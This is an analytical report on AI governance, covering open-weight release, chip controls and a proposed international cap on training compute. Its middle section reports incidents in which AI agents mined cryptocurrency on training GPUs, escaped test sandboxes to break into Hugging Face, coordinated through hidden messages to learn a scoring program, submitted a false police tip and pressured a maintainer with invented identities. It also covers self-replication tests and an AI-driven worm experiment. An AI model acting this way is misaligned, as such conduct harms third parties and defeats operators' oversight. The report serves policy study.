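Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open weights without offering an alternative may move the danger to places where it is harder to see. He starts from the uneven distribution of the world's computing power, citing a 2024 survey that found cloud regions with GPUs in only 30 countries, with nearly half of those regions in the United States and China. Most countries can't train a leading model, but they can download one and adapt it.

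Gomes expects that if governments take that option away, some people will use unapproved models through informal channels, others will become more dependent on foreign cloud companies, and some will turn to suppliers outside Western regulation. He cites chip smuggling as evidence, along with a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that their employees were using prohibited AI tools.

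This evidence shows that people evade restrictions, but not that evasion cancels out the benefit. If a ban stops nine users in ten and the tenth becomes harder to monitor, total risk may still fall. The survey also concerned employers' bans on public AI tools, which are quite different from a government ban on publishing weights. Chip smuggling evades hardware controls, the kind Gomes himself favors.

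The prediction that users will turn to other suppliers has better support. The think tank ORF Middle East argues that American restrictions have moved the frontier elsewhere without reducing attacks, and that Chinese laboratories now lead in open releases. American companies also have commercial reasons to keep their best models closed, so restrictions may not be the main cause of that lead. Whatever the cause, a company that cannot get an American model can download a Chinese one.

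Gomes also argues that closed models share the weakness that worries critics of open ones, since Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to remove safeguards from a hosted model. The comparison is only partly fair, because OpenAI can inspect the examples a customer submits, refuse the job or shut down the resulting model, while the developer of an open model can do none of these things.

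Gomes proposes building controls into the chips instead. One proposal, FlexHEG, would put a tamper-proof processor alongside the AI chip to check whether the owner was following agreed rules. Gomes suggests starting with three rules. The hardware would keep a signed record of training runs above a certain size. The most capable models would run only as registered copies on approved hardware. Chips would also have to check in periodically or lose some of their functions.

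The second rule is the most relevant to agents because it could stop an agent from copying itself to new machines. But an ordinary weights file runs on any chip with enough memory. To tie a model to approved hardware, the developer would presumably have to encrypt the weights and release the key only to approved chips. That would end open release as people now understand it for the strongest models. The first rule would probably miss fine-tuning that removes safeguards, because it takes so little compute.

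Gomes also acknowledges that older chips would keep working for years without the new controls, and that the few companies that make AI chips would have to cooperate. Governments could abuse a remote off-switch, so he wants several parties to approve any use of it and independent auditors to check the records. He accepts that restricting access can reduce real risks, especially for extreme capabilities.

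### The argument for a limit on release

The opposing argument is that publication is permanent, so the company has good reason to wait when the possible harm is severe and the tests are imperfect. If it waits, it can still publish later.

A government or developer could test each model before release and withhold the weights only if the model exceeded a set level of danger, for example by completing a specified attack on a test network without help. Papadatos, of the research organisation SaferAI, told The Next Web that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He argued that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

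Supporters of open release reply that potential victims need strong models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when two OpenAI models broke into its systems in July 2026, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. ORF Middle East adds that American companies offer their most capable hacking models to only a few hundred approved organisations, and nobody can know in advance who will be attacked next. Papadatos considers Delangue's claim overstated. The incident shows that an open model can help a defender in an emergency, but one incident can't show whether open models help defenders more than attackers overall.

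Another objection is that it is already too late for access controls. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the United States and four allies as a sign that the agencies no longer thought it possible to keep such skills out of the wrong hands. This is a good argument against expecting secrecy to last, but a weaker one against withholding the next, more dangerous model, because the models already in circulation don't have its abilities.

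### What a few months buy, and for whom

Raschka's figures roughly indicate which countries would have to join a limit on release. On 3 December, the best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. If the United States alone had prohibited the release of open models at both levels of capability, Ergo would not have come out, but everyone could still have downloaded Kimi, so the gap would have stayed at 93 days. If China alone had done so, Ergo would have been the best remaining model, and the gap would have grown by 84 days. A much longer delay would require both countries to take part, and developers elsewhere could still catch up later.

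The current delay between the best closed models and comparable open ones is most useful to organisations that already have access to the closed models and can repair software quickly, such as the members of Project Glasswing. A software company can use that time to find and fix flaws in its products, but its customers benefit only if they install the fixes.

Fixes can even help attackers in the meantime. Open-source projects often publish a fix in their code before they send the update to users, and a skilled reader can work out the flaw from it. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an open model, could turn such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. An organisation that takes months to install updates may therefore gain little from the delay.

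Criminals without a model of their own gain the most when a capable open model is published. A state with strong developers gains less because it hardly has to wait for others to publish one. Open models are also cheap to use. AISI estimated that one long attempt on a simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the older Claude models. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but about 70 attempts with it would cost the same as one with Claude.

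The same few months are short compared with the time Gomes's hardware controls would need. Matsuoka spreads the cost of an AI chip over four years, and many chips stay in use for longer. Chips that companies have already bought could therefore run several more generations of open models before chips with controls replaced them. By then, if Epoch AI's one-year estimate is still about right, models as capable as today's best would have been running for years on home computers, which rules for data-centre chips don't cover. Hardware controls could still limit models that don't yet exist and agents run in very large numbers. A limit on release could start sooner, but the length of the delay would depend on how soon the least cautious developer able to match the model released its own.

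## What agents have done with resources nobody gave them

Controls on chips, cloud accounts and model weights determine who can obtain them. In 2025 and 2026, several agents took computing power, accounts or data that nobody had given them. These agents were working for AI developers and a government testing institute, which already had the chips and models they needed and would have passed a customer check.

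### Cryptocurrency mining on training chips

A team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba trained an agent model called ROME partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's report, says that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred over several training runs, and the team found that the alert times matched episodes in its logs when the agent was running code.

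The agent used some of the GPUs meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency. It also probed the internal network and opened a connection to an outside computer. None of this was part of its assigned tasks. The mining took compute away from training and raised the team's costs, but *Let It Flow* gives no figures for the number of GPUs, the time spent mining or the money earned.

Those figures would be useful because mining is one of the most direct ways for a program to turn compute into money, and an agent without an operator would have to cover its own costs. ROME paid for neither chips nor electricity, so any income would have been profit. An agent that rented the same chips at market prices might well have lost money. The team considered the mining a side effect of training and did not report the agent spending anything. They responded by training it further on examples in which an agent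 met similar hazards and acted safely.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking problems, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. To measure their full ability, it had left out many of the safeguards it uses on its public models. The test machines were supposed to have no internet access, but the agents found unknown flaws in the surrounding software and got out.

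According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face. They gained full control of one server and obtained some private data, along with credentials for the company's messaging platform. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that they had tampered with public models or datasets. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that the agents also used accounts on four other services, one to relay traffic and another to store data. Inside OpenAI, they gained administrator access to a research cluster. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

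Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. It had already stopped it when it published its disclosure on 16 July, though it didn't know whose agents were responsible. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. A security alert on 19 July then led OpenAI to discover that its own agents were responsible, 54 days after one of them had first reached the internet. An OpenAI team had seen disallowed internet access in late May. The company dealt with a related outage in early July without understanding what the agents had been doing, then resumed testing.

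Hugging Face fixed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials. OpenAI stopped the test runs, then deactivated and encrypted the research model. It could do this because it had never published the weights.

OpenAI had meant most of these agents to work separately, each on its own problem, but they found a way to leave each other messages. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research later counted about 1,200 agents doing so, according to Forlini. About 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI wrote that the messages let agents pool the computing power of separate runs. Agents can therefore put much more compute into a combined effort than an operator planned for, even if each one stays within its own limit.

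The agents could have kept running without the servers. METR and Redwood Research told Fortune that the agents had already worked out how to produce answers to the hacking problems, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. The effort was wasted, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make the check the agents were worried about. Some agents read the messages and declined to take part. One wrote in its reasoning that the activity was "clearly infrastructure hacking".

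### Claude on real systems and websites

Anthropic found several cases when it searched its own records. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four intrusions into real organisations' systems, all during hacking tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty setting had left it connected. In one run, Mythos 5 made a software package available for about an hour, and it ran on fifteen computers belonging to people unconnected to the test. The model also tried and failed to obtain money during that run, according to *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank.

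The fourth intrusion by Anthropic's own model happened in January 2026, and Anthropic did not find it until August. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed some test runs that had internet access. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The victims' defences evidently hadn't led anyone to Anthropic in the seven months before it found the intrusion.

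Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes milder behaviour on real websites, some run by US federal, state and local government agencies. Claude models ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and got around limits in their own web-reading tool. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found so far had minimal real-world impact. It briefed the White House and notified each agency involved.

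On 18 July, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out practice tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). It reached a page about an unsolved homicide and submitted a made-up tip through a Philadelphia police form. The police marked the tip as spam and did not pass it on for investigation, but they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

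Claude's instructions had forbidden several actions, including logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data and buying anything, but not submitting forms. Claude therefore did something its operator had not ruled out but plainly would not have wanted. A list of permitted actions would have prevented this more reliably than a list of forbidden ones, and would fit Stix and colleagues' advice on minimum access. Anthropic instead turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour.

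In another case, AISI deliberately allowed internet access during a hacking test. Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious run, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used invented online identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. IST notes that AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

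### Which restrictions would have helped

Chip export controls had little bearing on these cases. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI could all obtain chips lawfully. The GPUs that ROME used for mining stayed where the team had put them, so a location check would not have detected the mining. An export rule could have prevented it only by keeping the chips from the Alibaba-affiliated team, which would also have prevented the training.

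Identity checks by cloud companies would not have helped much either. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used credentials that other people had left exposed on the internet, so they logged in to accounts that belonged to existing customers. Even if a provider had verified those customers' identities, it would have had no reason to refuse the logins.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall did catch ROME, however, by detecting unusual network traffic. Nobody had to read what the model wrote, which avoids some of the privacy objections to inspecting customers' requests. Monitoring only for spikes in computing use would probably have missed the mining, because a training run is supposed to keep its GPUs busy. The firewall also couldn't distinguish an agent from an ordinary intruder, so the team had to work that out from its own logs.

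Limits on who may use a model did not prevent the attack in the OpenAI case, because the developer itself was running the research model behind most of it. The public had never had access to that model. A law that delayed public release of dangerous models would not have applied to this test unless it also set conditions for internal use. In the Philadelphia case, the problem is that rules for the most capable models would be unlikely to cover Haiku 4.5.

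The choice of agent software mattered, although restricting access to it would have been pointless if that meant keeping it from OpenAI. After the incident, OpenAI tested how often its models attacked infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI used the agent software and instructions from ChatGPT. OpenAI also estimated that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight from the incident. It is still good evidence that the company had useful protections and was not using them where it needed them most.

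IST found three conditions common to the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI hacking tests: some of the safety classifiers were disabled, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet. The people running the tests controlled all three. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

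One access restriction hindered the defenders. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The safeguards could not distinguish a company investigating a break-in from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. It said that this was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advised defenders to have a model ready that they can run themselves. A list of verified defenders would also solve this problem, provided the victim was on it before the attack. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its own list afterwards.

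Official responses in the United States also came after the event. A House subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records, according to IST. These steps can establish what went wrong and who should be held responsible, but they can shorten the time an agent goes unnoticed only if they lead to monitoring requirements.

### Tests of the skills an agent would need

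In all these cases an operator supplied the model's computing power, and the agent stopped when the operator stopped it or the run ended. Researchers have separately tested whether agents could keep running without an operator. In April 2025 AISI published RepliBench, which has 86 such tasks in 20 groups. The tasks cover obtaining money and compute, copying model weights off a server, starting copies on new machines, and keeping them running there.

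Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models AISI tested, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, or in nine when only the hardest versions of the tasks were counted. The models could rent servers from cloud companies but had trouble with know-your-customer checks. In December 2025, AISI reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

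All of these models are now old, and current ones would probably do better. But scores on separate tasks can overstate what an agent could do in practice, because it would have to complete every stage in order and a single failure could end the attempt. An agent with an independent 80% chance of completing each of four stages would complete all four about 41% of the time.

Agents' difficulty with identity checks is the most useful result for access control, because it suggests that universal checks by cloud companies could have slowed an ownerless agent in 2025. That difficulty may not last, since Mythos 5 invented online identities in AISI's hacking test little more than a year later, although a fake profile is much easier to make than a convincing passport.

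*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tested copying in a continuous experiment. A worm is malicious software that spreads by copying itself from one machine to another. Older worms carried a fixed set of attacks, so installing the right patches stopped them. The researchers built a worm that used a language model to choose its attack for each machine. They released it on an isolated network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and internet-connected devices, and ran the experiment 15 times, each for seven days without human help.

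On average, the worm gained high-level access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 61.8% of the network. Copies made further copies for up to seven generations. The worm used an open-weight model small enough to run on one GPU. When it captured a machine with a suitable GPU, it installed the model there to handle the reasoning for copies on weaker machines. It also used published warnings to exploit three flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended.

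A worm like this would avoid most controls on chips and cloud services because it doesn't buy chips, open an account or call a company's model. Since its victims pay for the computing, it could meet Qu and colleagues' financial condition with no income. The supply of GPUs would still limit it, because only some captured machines could run the model.

Guan and colleagues conclude that self-sustaining AI threats are "no longer theoretical". Their experiment supports this for a network they had deliberately given common weaknesses, and with agent software that skilled researchers had written for the purpose. They also left out features that would have helped the worm hide. The results measure how far the worm spread, so they don't establish whether its copies would have survived a determined effort to remove them. The experiment measured one side of Qu and colleagues' second inequality, the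 rate at which new copies appear, but provides little evidence about the rate at which people could take them down.

No documented agent has sustained itself in the real world without an operator. ROME earned or tried to earn money on its operator's chips, and OpenAI's agents ran commands on other companies' servers while their models kept running on OpenAI's own. Guan and colleagues' worm ran without help, but only inside a network its makers had built and could switch off.

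### Stopping an agent that has no operator

If an ownerless agent ran on its own copy of a model's weights, defenders would have to find every copy of the agent, rebuild each machine it was on and close the flaw it had used. Hugging Face did this within days on its own servers. If a worm reached thousands of networks, thousands of organisations would have to do the same, many of them without staff like Hugging Face's, and any copy they missed could spread again.

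In a 2025 study for RAND, an American research organisation, Vermeer examined what governments could try if an agent had spread around the world. According to Barnett, the options included setting off high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, which damage electronics on the ground, and shutting down the global internet. Barnett doubts that even these would be enough. Some data centres, for example, are shielded against electromagnetic pulses, so copies of the agent could survive there.

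Both options would also do enormous harm. A pulse strong enough to disable data centres over a wide area would also damage hospitals, power grids and phone networks. An internet shutdown would keep copies from reaching new networks, but a copy with its own weights and GPU could keep working on the machines it already controlled. Repair teams would lose the connection they needed to share fixes and warn each other. When the internet came back, the surviving copies could start spreading again.

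A government would also have to be sure that the agent was dangerous enough to justify the damage. Barnett points out that some agents might copy themselves widely yet be far from capable of large-scale harm. For those agents, gradually removing the copies would be better, even if it took years and missed some.

Guan and colleagues propose that organisations act earlier by dividing networks so that one captured machine can't reach all the others, watching for signs of AI-driven worms, and adapting the worm they built to find and patch weaknesses before an attacker finds them. Owners of GPUs have a particular reason to do this, because a worm of this design needs their machines to run its AI model. Protecting those machines first would leave the worm's other copies with fewer machines to send requests to.

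## A proposed worldwide cap on training and register of chips

Removing an agent that has copied itself across thousands of networks might take years, so some researchers want governments to stop developers from training its model in the first place. The strictest detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition of states to delay, possibly for decades, the development of AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

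### What the agreement would require

The agreement would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. This limit is deliberately below the frontier; DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model in 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, who would see the code and data first and permit only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of existing models, because Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can recall open-weight models that have already been released.

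Governments would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s and bring it into a facility that inspectors can visit. They would register the chips' locations, types and quantities, and update the list at least every 90 days. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move them into a larger centre and use them remotely.

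Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. A factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could buy chips from one another but would normally not sell them to countries outside the agreement.

Inspectors would then have to check that nobody was using the registered chips for prohibited training. Training currently needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so slow network cables could keep a data centre from training large new models while letting it run existing ones. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use and rerun declared jobs to see whether the operator had described them honestly.

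The agreement would restrict research on more efficient training, on training across scattered clusters and on better AI chips, but not work on applications such as drug discovery. To verify this, the two lead countries would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, which is few enough to track. Monitoring a wider group, such as the roughly 70,000 people who attend the leading AI conferences, would be much harder.

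### Why the plan starts with training

Under the agreement, people could keep using existing models. Barnett, who helped write it, argues that governments should prevent the creation of dangerous models because they may be unable to contain such models later. He also counts a model as dangerous if it could help build a dangerous successor or if someone could modify it into a dangerous model.

A developer would struggle to prove that it had deleted such a model, because training produces many copies. The developer runs the weights on many chips at once and saves versions along the way. It could hand over every copy the inspectors knew about and still have one made before they arrived. If the model could also copy itself to new machines, even measures as drastic as those in RAND's study might not stop it.

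This argument depends on acting early. Frontier models in 2025 used 10 to 100 times more training compute than the proposed cap allows, so an agreement in force that year would have stopped developers from training at that scale. An agreement signed now would come after the release of powerful models such as Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download. Scher and colleagues wrote that once a model exists that could cause catastrophe merely by running, governments would also have to use more invasive means to control inference.

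### How many chips a person could keep

Scher and colleagues set the limit for unmonitored chips at 16 H100s partly because few individuals own that many. Together, 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Under favourable conditions, they would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations, the level that requires approval, and two years to perform 10^24, the prohibited level.

The agreement mentions eight H100s as a possible later limit. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, suggests about the same number, on the grounds that nobody knows how large a cluster has to be before it becomes dangerous. Setting the limit too low would hamper a few people's projects, but setting it too high could, in the book's view, kill everyone. Nine H100s, enough to exceed such a limit, would cost at least $270,000.

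People could still run agents under either limit. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, enough for a compressed copy of the open-weight model GLM-5.2. Under the 16-chip rule, a person could keep eight H200s and run a model of about 1 terabyte. Kimi K3, at 1.56 terabytes, would exceed the memory limit and have to run in a monitored facility. Removing a model's safeguards by fine-tuning takes far less than 10^22 FLOP, so it would need no approval. With only the private allowance of chips, a small group would find it hard to train a powerful new model in secret, but it could still run agents on many of the models it already had.

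### Aguirre's caps on training and inference

*How to not build AGI*, Anthony Aguirre's 2025 chapter in Keep the Future Human, proposes much higher limits but applies them to running models as well as training them. It would cap the total compute used to produce any model's output at 10^27 FLOP, 1,000 times MIRI's training cap. It would also limit an AI system to 10^20 operations a second, which Aguirre roughly converts to about 100,000 H100s running inference.

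One copy of Kimi K3 on 32 H200s uses at most about 3 × 10^16 operations a second, roughly 1/3,000 of the proposed speed limit. The limit, which is meant to prevent a runaway superintelligence, would therefore hardly affect ordinary agents.

Two of Aguirre's other ideas would affect autonomous agents more. One is a chip that performs a set amount of inference and then needs a new licence. The licence issuer could stop an agent running on such chips by withholding the next licence, even if the agent had no operator. The other is strict liability for systems that combine high capability, generality and autonomy, so that the companies that create or host them would pay for harm without anyone having to prove fault. This would give hosts a reason to refuse ownerless agents, though it would do little to deter hosts beyond the reach of the courts.

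### How the cap could fail

Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development, and rates how easily they could reverse each one.

| Pathway | What would go wrong | Can governments reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Existing chips go untracked | Smuggling, stockpiles and military sites hide too many of them | Difficult |
| New chips go untracked | Production spreads to more factories and countries | Difficult |
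| Owners defeat chip monitoring | Inspectors can no longer trust what they measure | Yes |
| Distributed training | Developers train large models across small, permitted clusters | Difficult |
| Algorithmic progress | Dangerous models need less and less compute | Almost impossible |
| New methods and inference scaling | Training compute stops being a good guide to ability | Almost impossible |
| Research limits fail | Researchers move abroad or work in secret state programmes | Difficult |
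| Someone develops a dangerous model | Governments have to monitor inference | Almost impossible |
| Someone releases a dangerous model | Copies run on small, unmonitored clusters | Almost impossible |
| Someone releases an autonomous model | The model obtains compute and copies itself | Almost impossible |
| Society depends on AI | Restraint becomes costly and unpopular | Difficult |
| AI companies gain influence | They lobby against restraint | Yes |
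| States refuse verification | Rivals cannot trust one another to comply | Yes |
| Weak deterrence | Violators expect no serious consequences | Yes |
| Geopolitical change | War or new AI powers make agreement harder | Difficult |

The five failures that Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse all involve software or knowledge, which people can copy. A government cannot make researchers forget a better training method, for example. Three of the four reversible failures are political, and a government can regain the will to enforce a rule. The ratings are Barnett's judgements, and he says nobody knows where the points of no return are.

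He therefore recommends less burdensome steps that governments could take before deciding on a cap. They could require new chips to report their location, limit the spread of chipmaking equipment, and encourage small customers to rent computing time instead of buying chips. Renting would keep the hardware in large data centres, where inspectors could find it.

### How long a margin lasts

Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10^25 FLOP to train today and the cap is 10^24, which leaves a tenfold margin. Better algorithms and data reduce the compute required, and the margin is gone once the requirement has fallen to a tenth of today's level. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, a margin of m lasts log m ÷ log r years. At a threefold fall each year, a tenfold margin lasts log 10 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.1 years.

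The threefold figure comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who studied models from 2012 to 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites two other estimates, of about threefold and about fourfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of ability, it measured how fast the smallest amount of compute yet used to reach it fell. The median was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% range from twofold to 50-fold.

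The same progress would weaken the limit on private chips, because a smaller cluster could do the same work. The last column of the table shows how soon one chip could do what 16 do today.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source | A tenfold margin lasts | One chip replaces 16 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues | 25 months | 30 months |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 12 months | 14 months |
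| 16-fold | MIRI, median | 10 months | 12 months |
| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average | 7 months | 8 months |

The fastest estimates are the least reliable. Epoch AI points out that calculations like MIRI's often fit a line through a handful of models and have occasionally produced absurd rates, such as 30,000-fold a year. MIRI expected about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% range from twofold to 200-fold. Even at the slowest rate in the table, the coalition would have to cut its thresholds by two-thirds every year and would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that such monitoring is possible and consider it morally undesirable, which is their main reason for restricting research as well as training.

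### Whether a cap would slow the discoveries themselves

Researchers need compute to test new methods, so a cap might slow efficiency gains even without a separate ban on research. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) investigates this using 36 innovations that went into two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, it estimates the total computation used in the original experiments and the speed of the hardware.

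Many of the innovations needed very little computation. The researchers who introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which is 1/250 of the agreement's threshold for monitoring. They worked on a single machine less than a tenth as fast as one H100. A quarter of the innovations took negligible computation, though some of these still needed many chips to test.

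A limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the 36 innovations, and so would a cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. People could therefore have made the rest with the chips that even the stricter private allowance would let them keep. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He thinks the same is true of American export controls, because rival states already have enough hardware for this research.

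The study counts only published experiments, so it leaves out failed attempts and secret work at closed laboratories. On the other hand, researchers with less compute would probably have used it more carefully. Compute requirements are also rising, and if the trend continues, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s, while innovations that use a significant amount of computation will typically need 10^24 FLOP. A cap might slow discoveries more by then than it would now.

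Some evidence suggests that a cap would reduce the benefit of discoveries even if it didn't prevent them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its estimated efficiency gains to the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data, both of which help more at larger scales. According to Epoch AI, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If efficiency gains depend on scale, developers confined to small training runs would gain less from each new idea. But the largest experiments used about 10^18 FLOP, and the 88% figure relies on extrapolating the results to runs 100,000 times larger.

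### Training across scattered chips

The agreement assumes that large training runs take place in large buildings. In distributed training, a developer instead divides the work among separate sites, which each train a copy of the model on different data and periodically combine their updates. Newer methods make these exchanges rare enough for ordinary internet connections. One project exchanged updates once every 38 minutes, and another, from 2026, trained a model with 72 billion weights over the internet.

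In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish a developer that spreads its work over several clusters from a community whose members contribute their own machines. A regulator who finds the developer can order it to stop, but a community project may have no one who can switch everything off.

A developer could also split a training run into smaller jobs to stay below reporting limits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a calculation that training BLOOM, an open model that took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, could in theory appear as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP each. The agreement's monitoring begins at 10^22 FLOP.

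MIRI found a related weakness in its own draft. The agreement prohibited secret distributed training, but someone could collect thousands of chips at small sites and, if inspectors found one site, deny that it was part of anything larger. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a simulation of such networks, which led MIRI to add a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes per cluster, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that this change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites.

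A network like this would need tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians, so somebody would probably report it. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, also recommends tracing the money. These defences are convincing against frontier-scale training with today's methods, although the simulation extends published results to sizes nobody has tried. The defences would weaken as algorithms improved and a dangerous model needed fewer sites. Koopmanschap and Barten, in *Is a pause enforceable?*, suggest that every enforcement measure may have a breakdown point, a training-run size below which it stops working.

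### What hardware monitoring can do now

Ansari assessed 20 ways to monitor chips, verify claims about their use or enforce limits, and rated them from currently deployable to speculative. Cloud billing records, rough power measurements and physical inspections are ready now. Software that recognises training jobs is ready where the data centre cooperates, and has identified them with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested it against operators who try to disguise these jobs.

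Chip registers and software that checks a chip's location need engineering but no fundamental research. Built-in operation counters, off-switches that a chip's owner can't remove, and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model still need research and development. One proposed off-switch consists of thousands of tiny circuits on each chip, which make the chip malfunction unless it receives regular authorisation. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that another four years would pass before enough of the new chips were in use.

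The tools a treaty would need most are therefore the least mature. Scher and colleagues' proposal doesn't wait for them. It would put inspectors in data centres from the start and switch chips off if inspectors can't verify their use. Inspections take a lot of labour, but the method already exists.

Ansari also argues that the hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof. A state laboratory could open and alter a few chips, but altering thousands one by one would be impractical, so it may be enough for tampering to leave marks that an inspector can find. A hidden flaw added during manufacturing would be a greater danger because it could affect a whole production run.

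The larger problem for limiting agents is that most of these tools are designed to detect training. A data centre that was only running existing models would pass inspection, even if one of those models was controlling an agent that was breaking into a hospital's network.

### Objections and replies

The researcher Sara Hooker opposes compute thresholds. In a 2024 paper quoted by Ansari, she called the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and fixed thresholds "shortsighted". For example, distillation and longer reasoning can make a model trained below a threshold as capable as one trained above it. However, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that weaker models may not make good use of very large amounts of extra computation.

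Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, reply that thresholds are one tool among many and should be supplemented by tests of what models can do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advises governments to update them, or to replace the measure if needed. These replies answer Hooker's objection well when a threshold only decides which models to examine more closely. But a ban has to work before the model exists, when there is nothing to test. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit abilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Their proposed agreement would let officials change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, and its research limits are meant to slow changes in the relationship between compute and ability. If those limits failed, Hooker's objection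 would apply in full.

Scher and colleagues accept that the cap would also hurt industry and financial markets, give up useful new abilities and end the American lead in AI. They argue that existing models would remain available, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify these losses. Readers who think the risk is much smaller, or that a cap would not reduce it much, have little reason to accept the losses.

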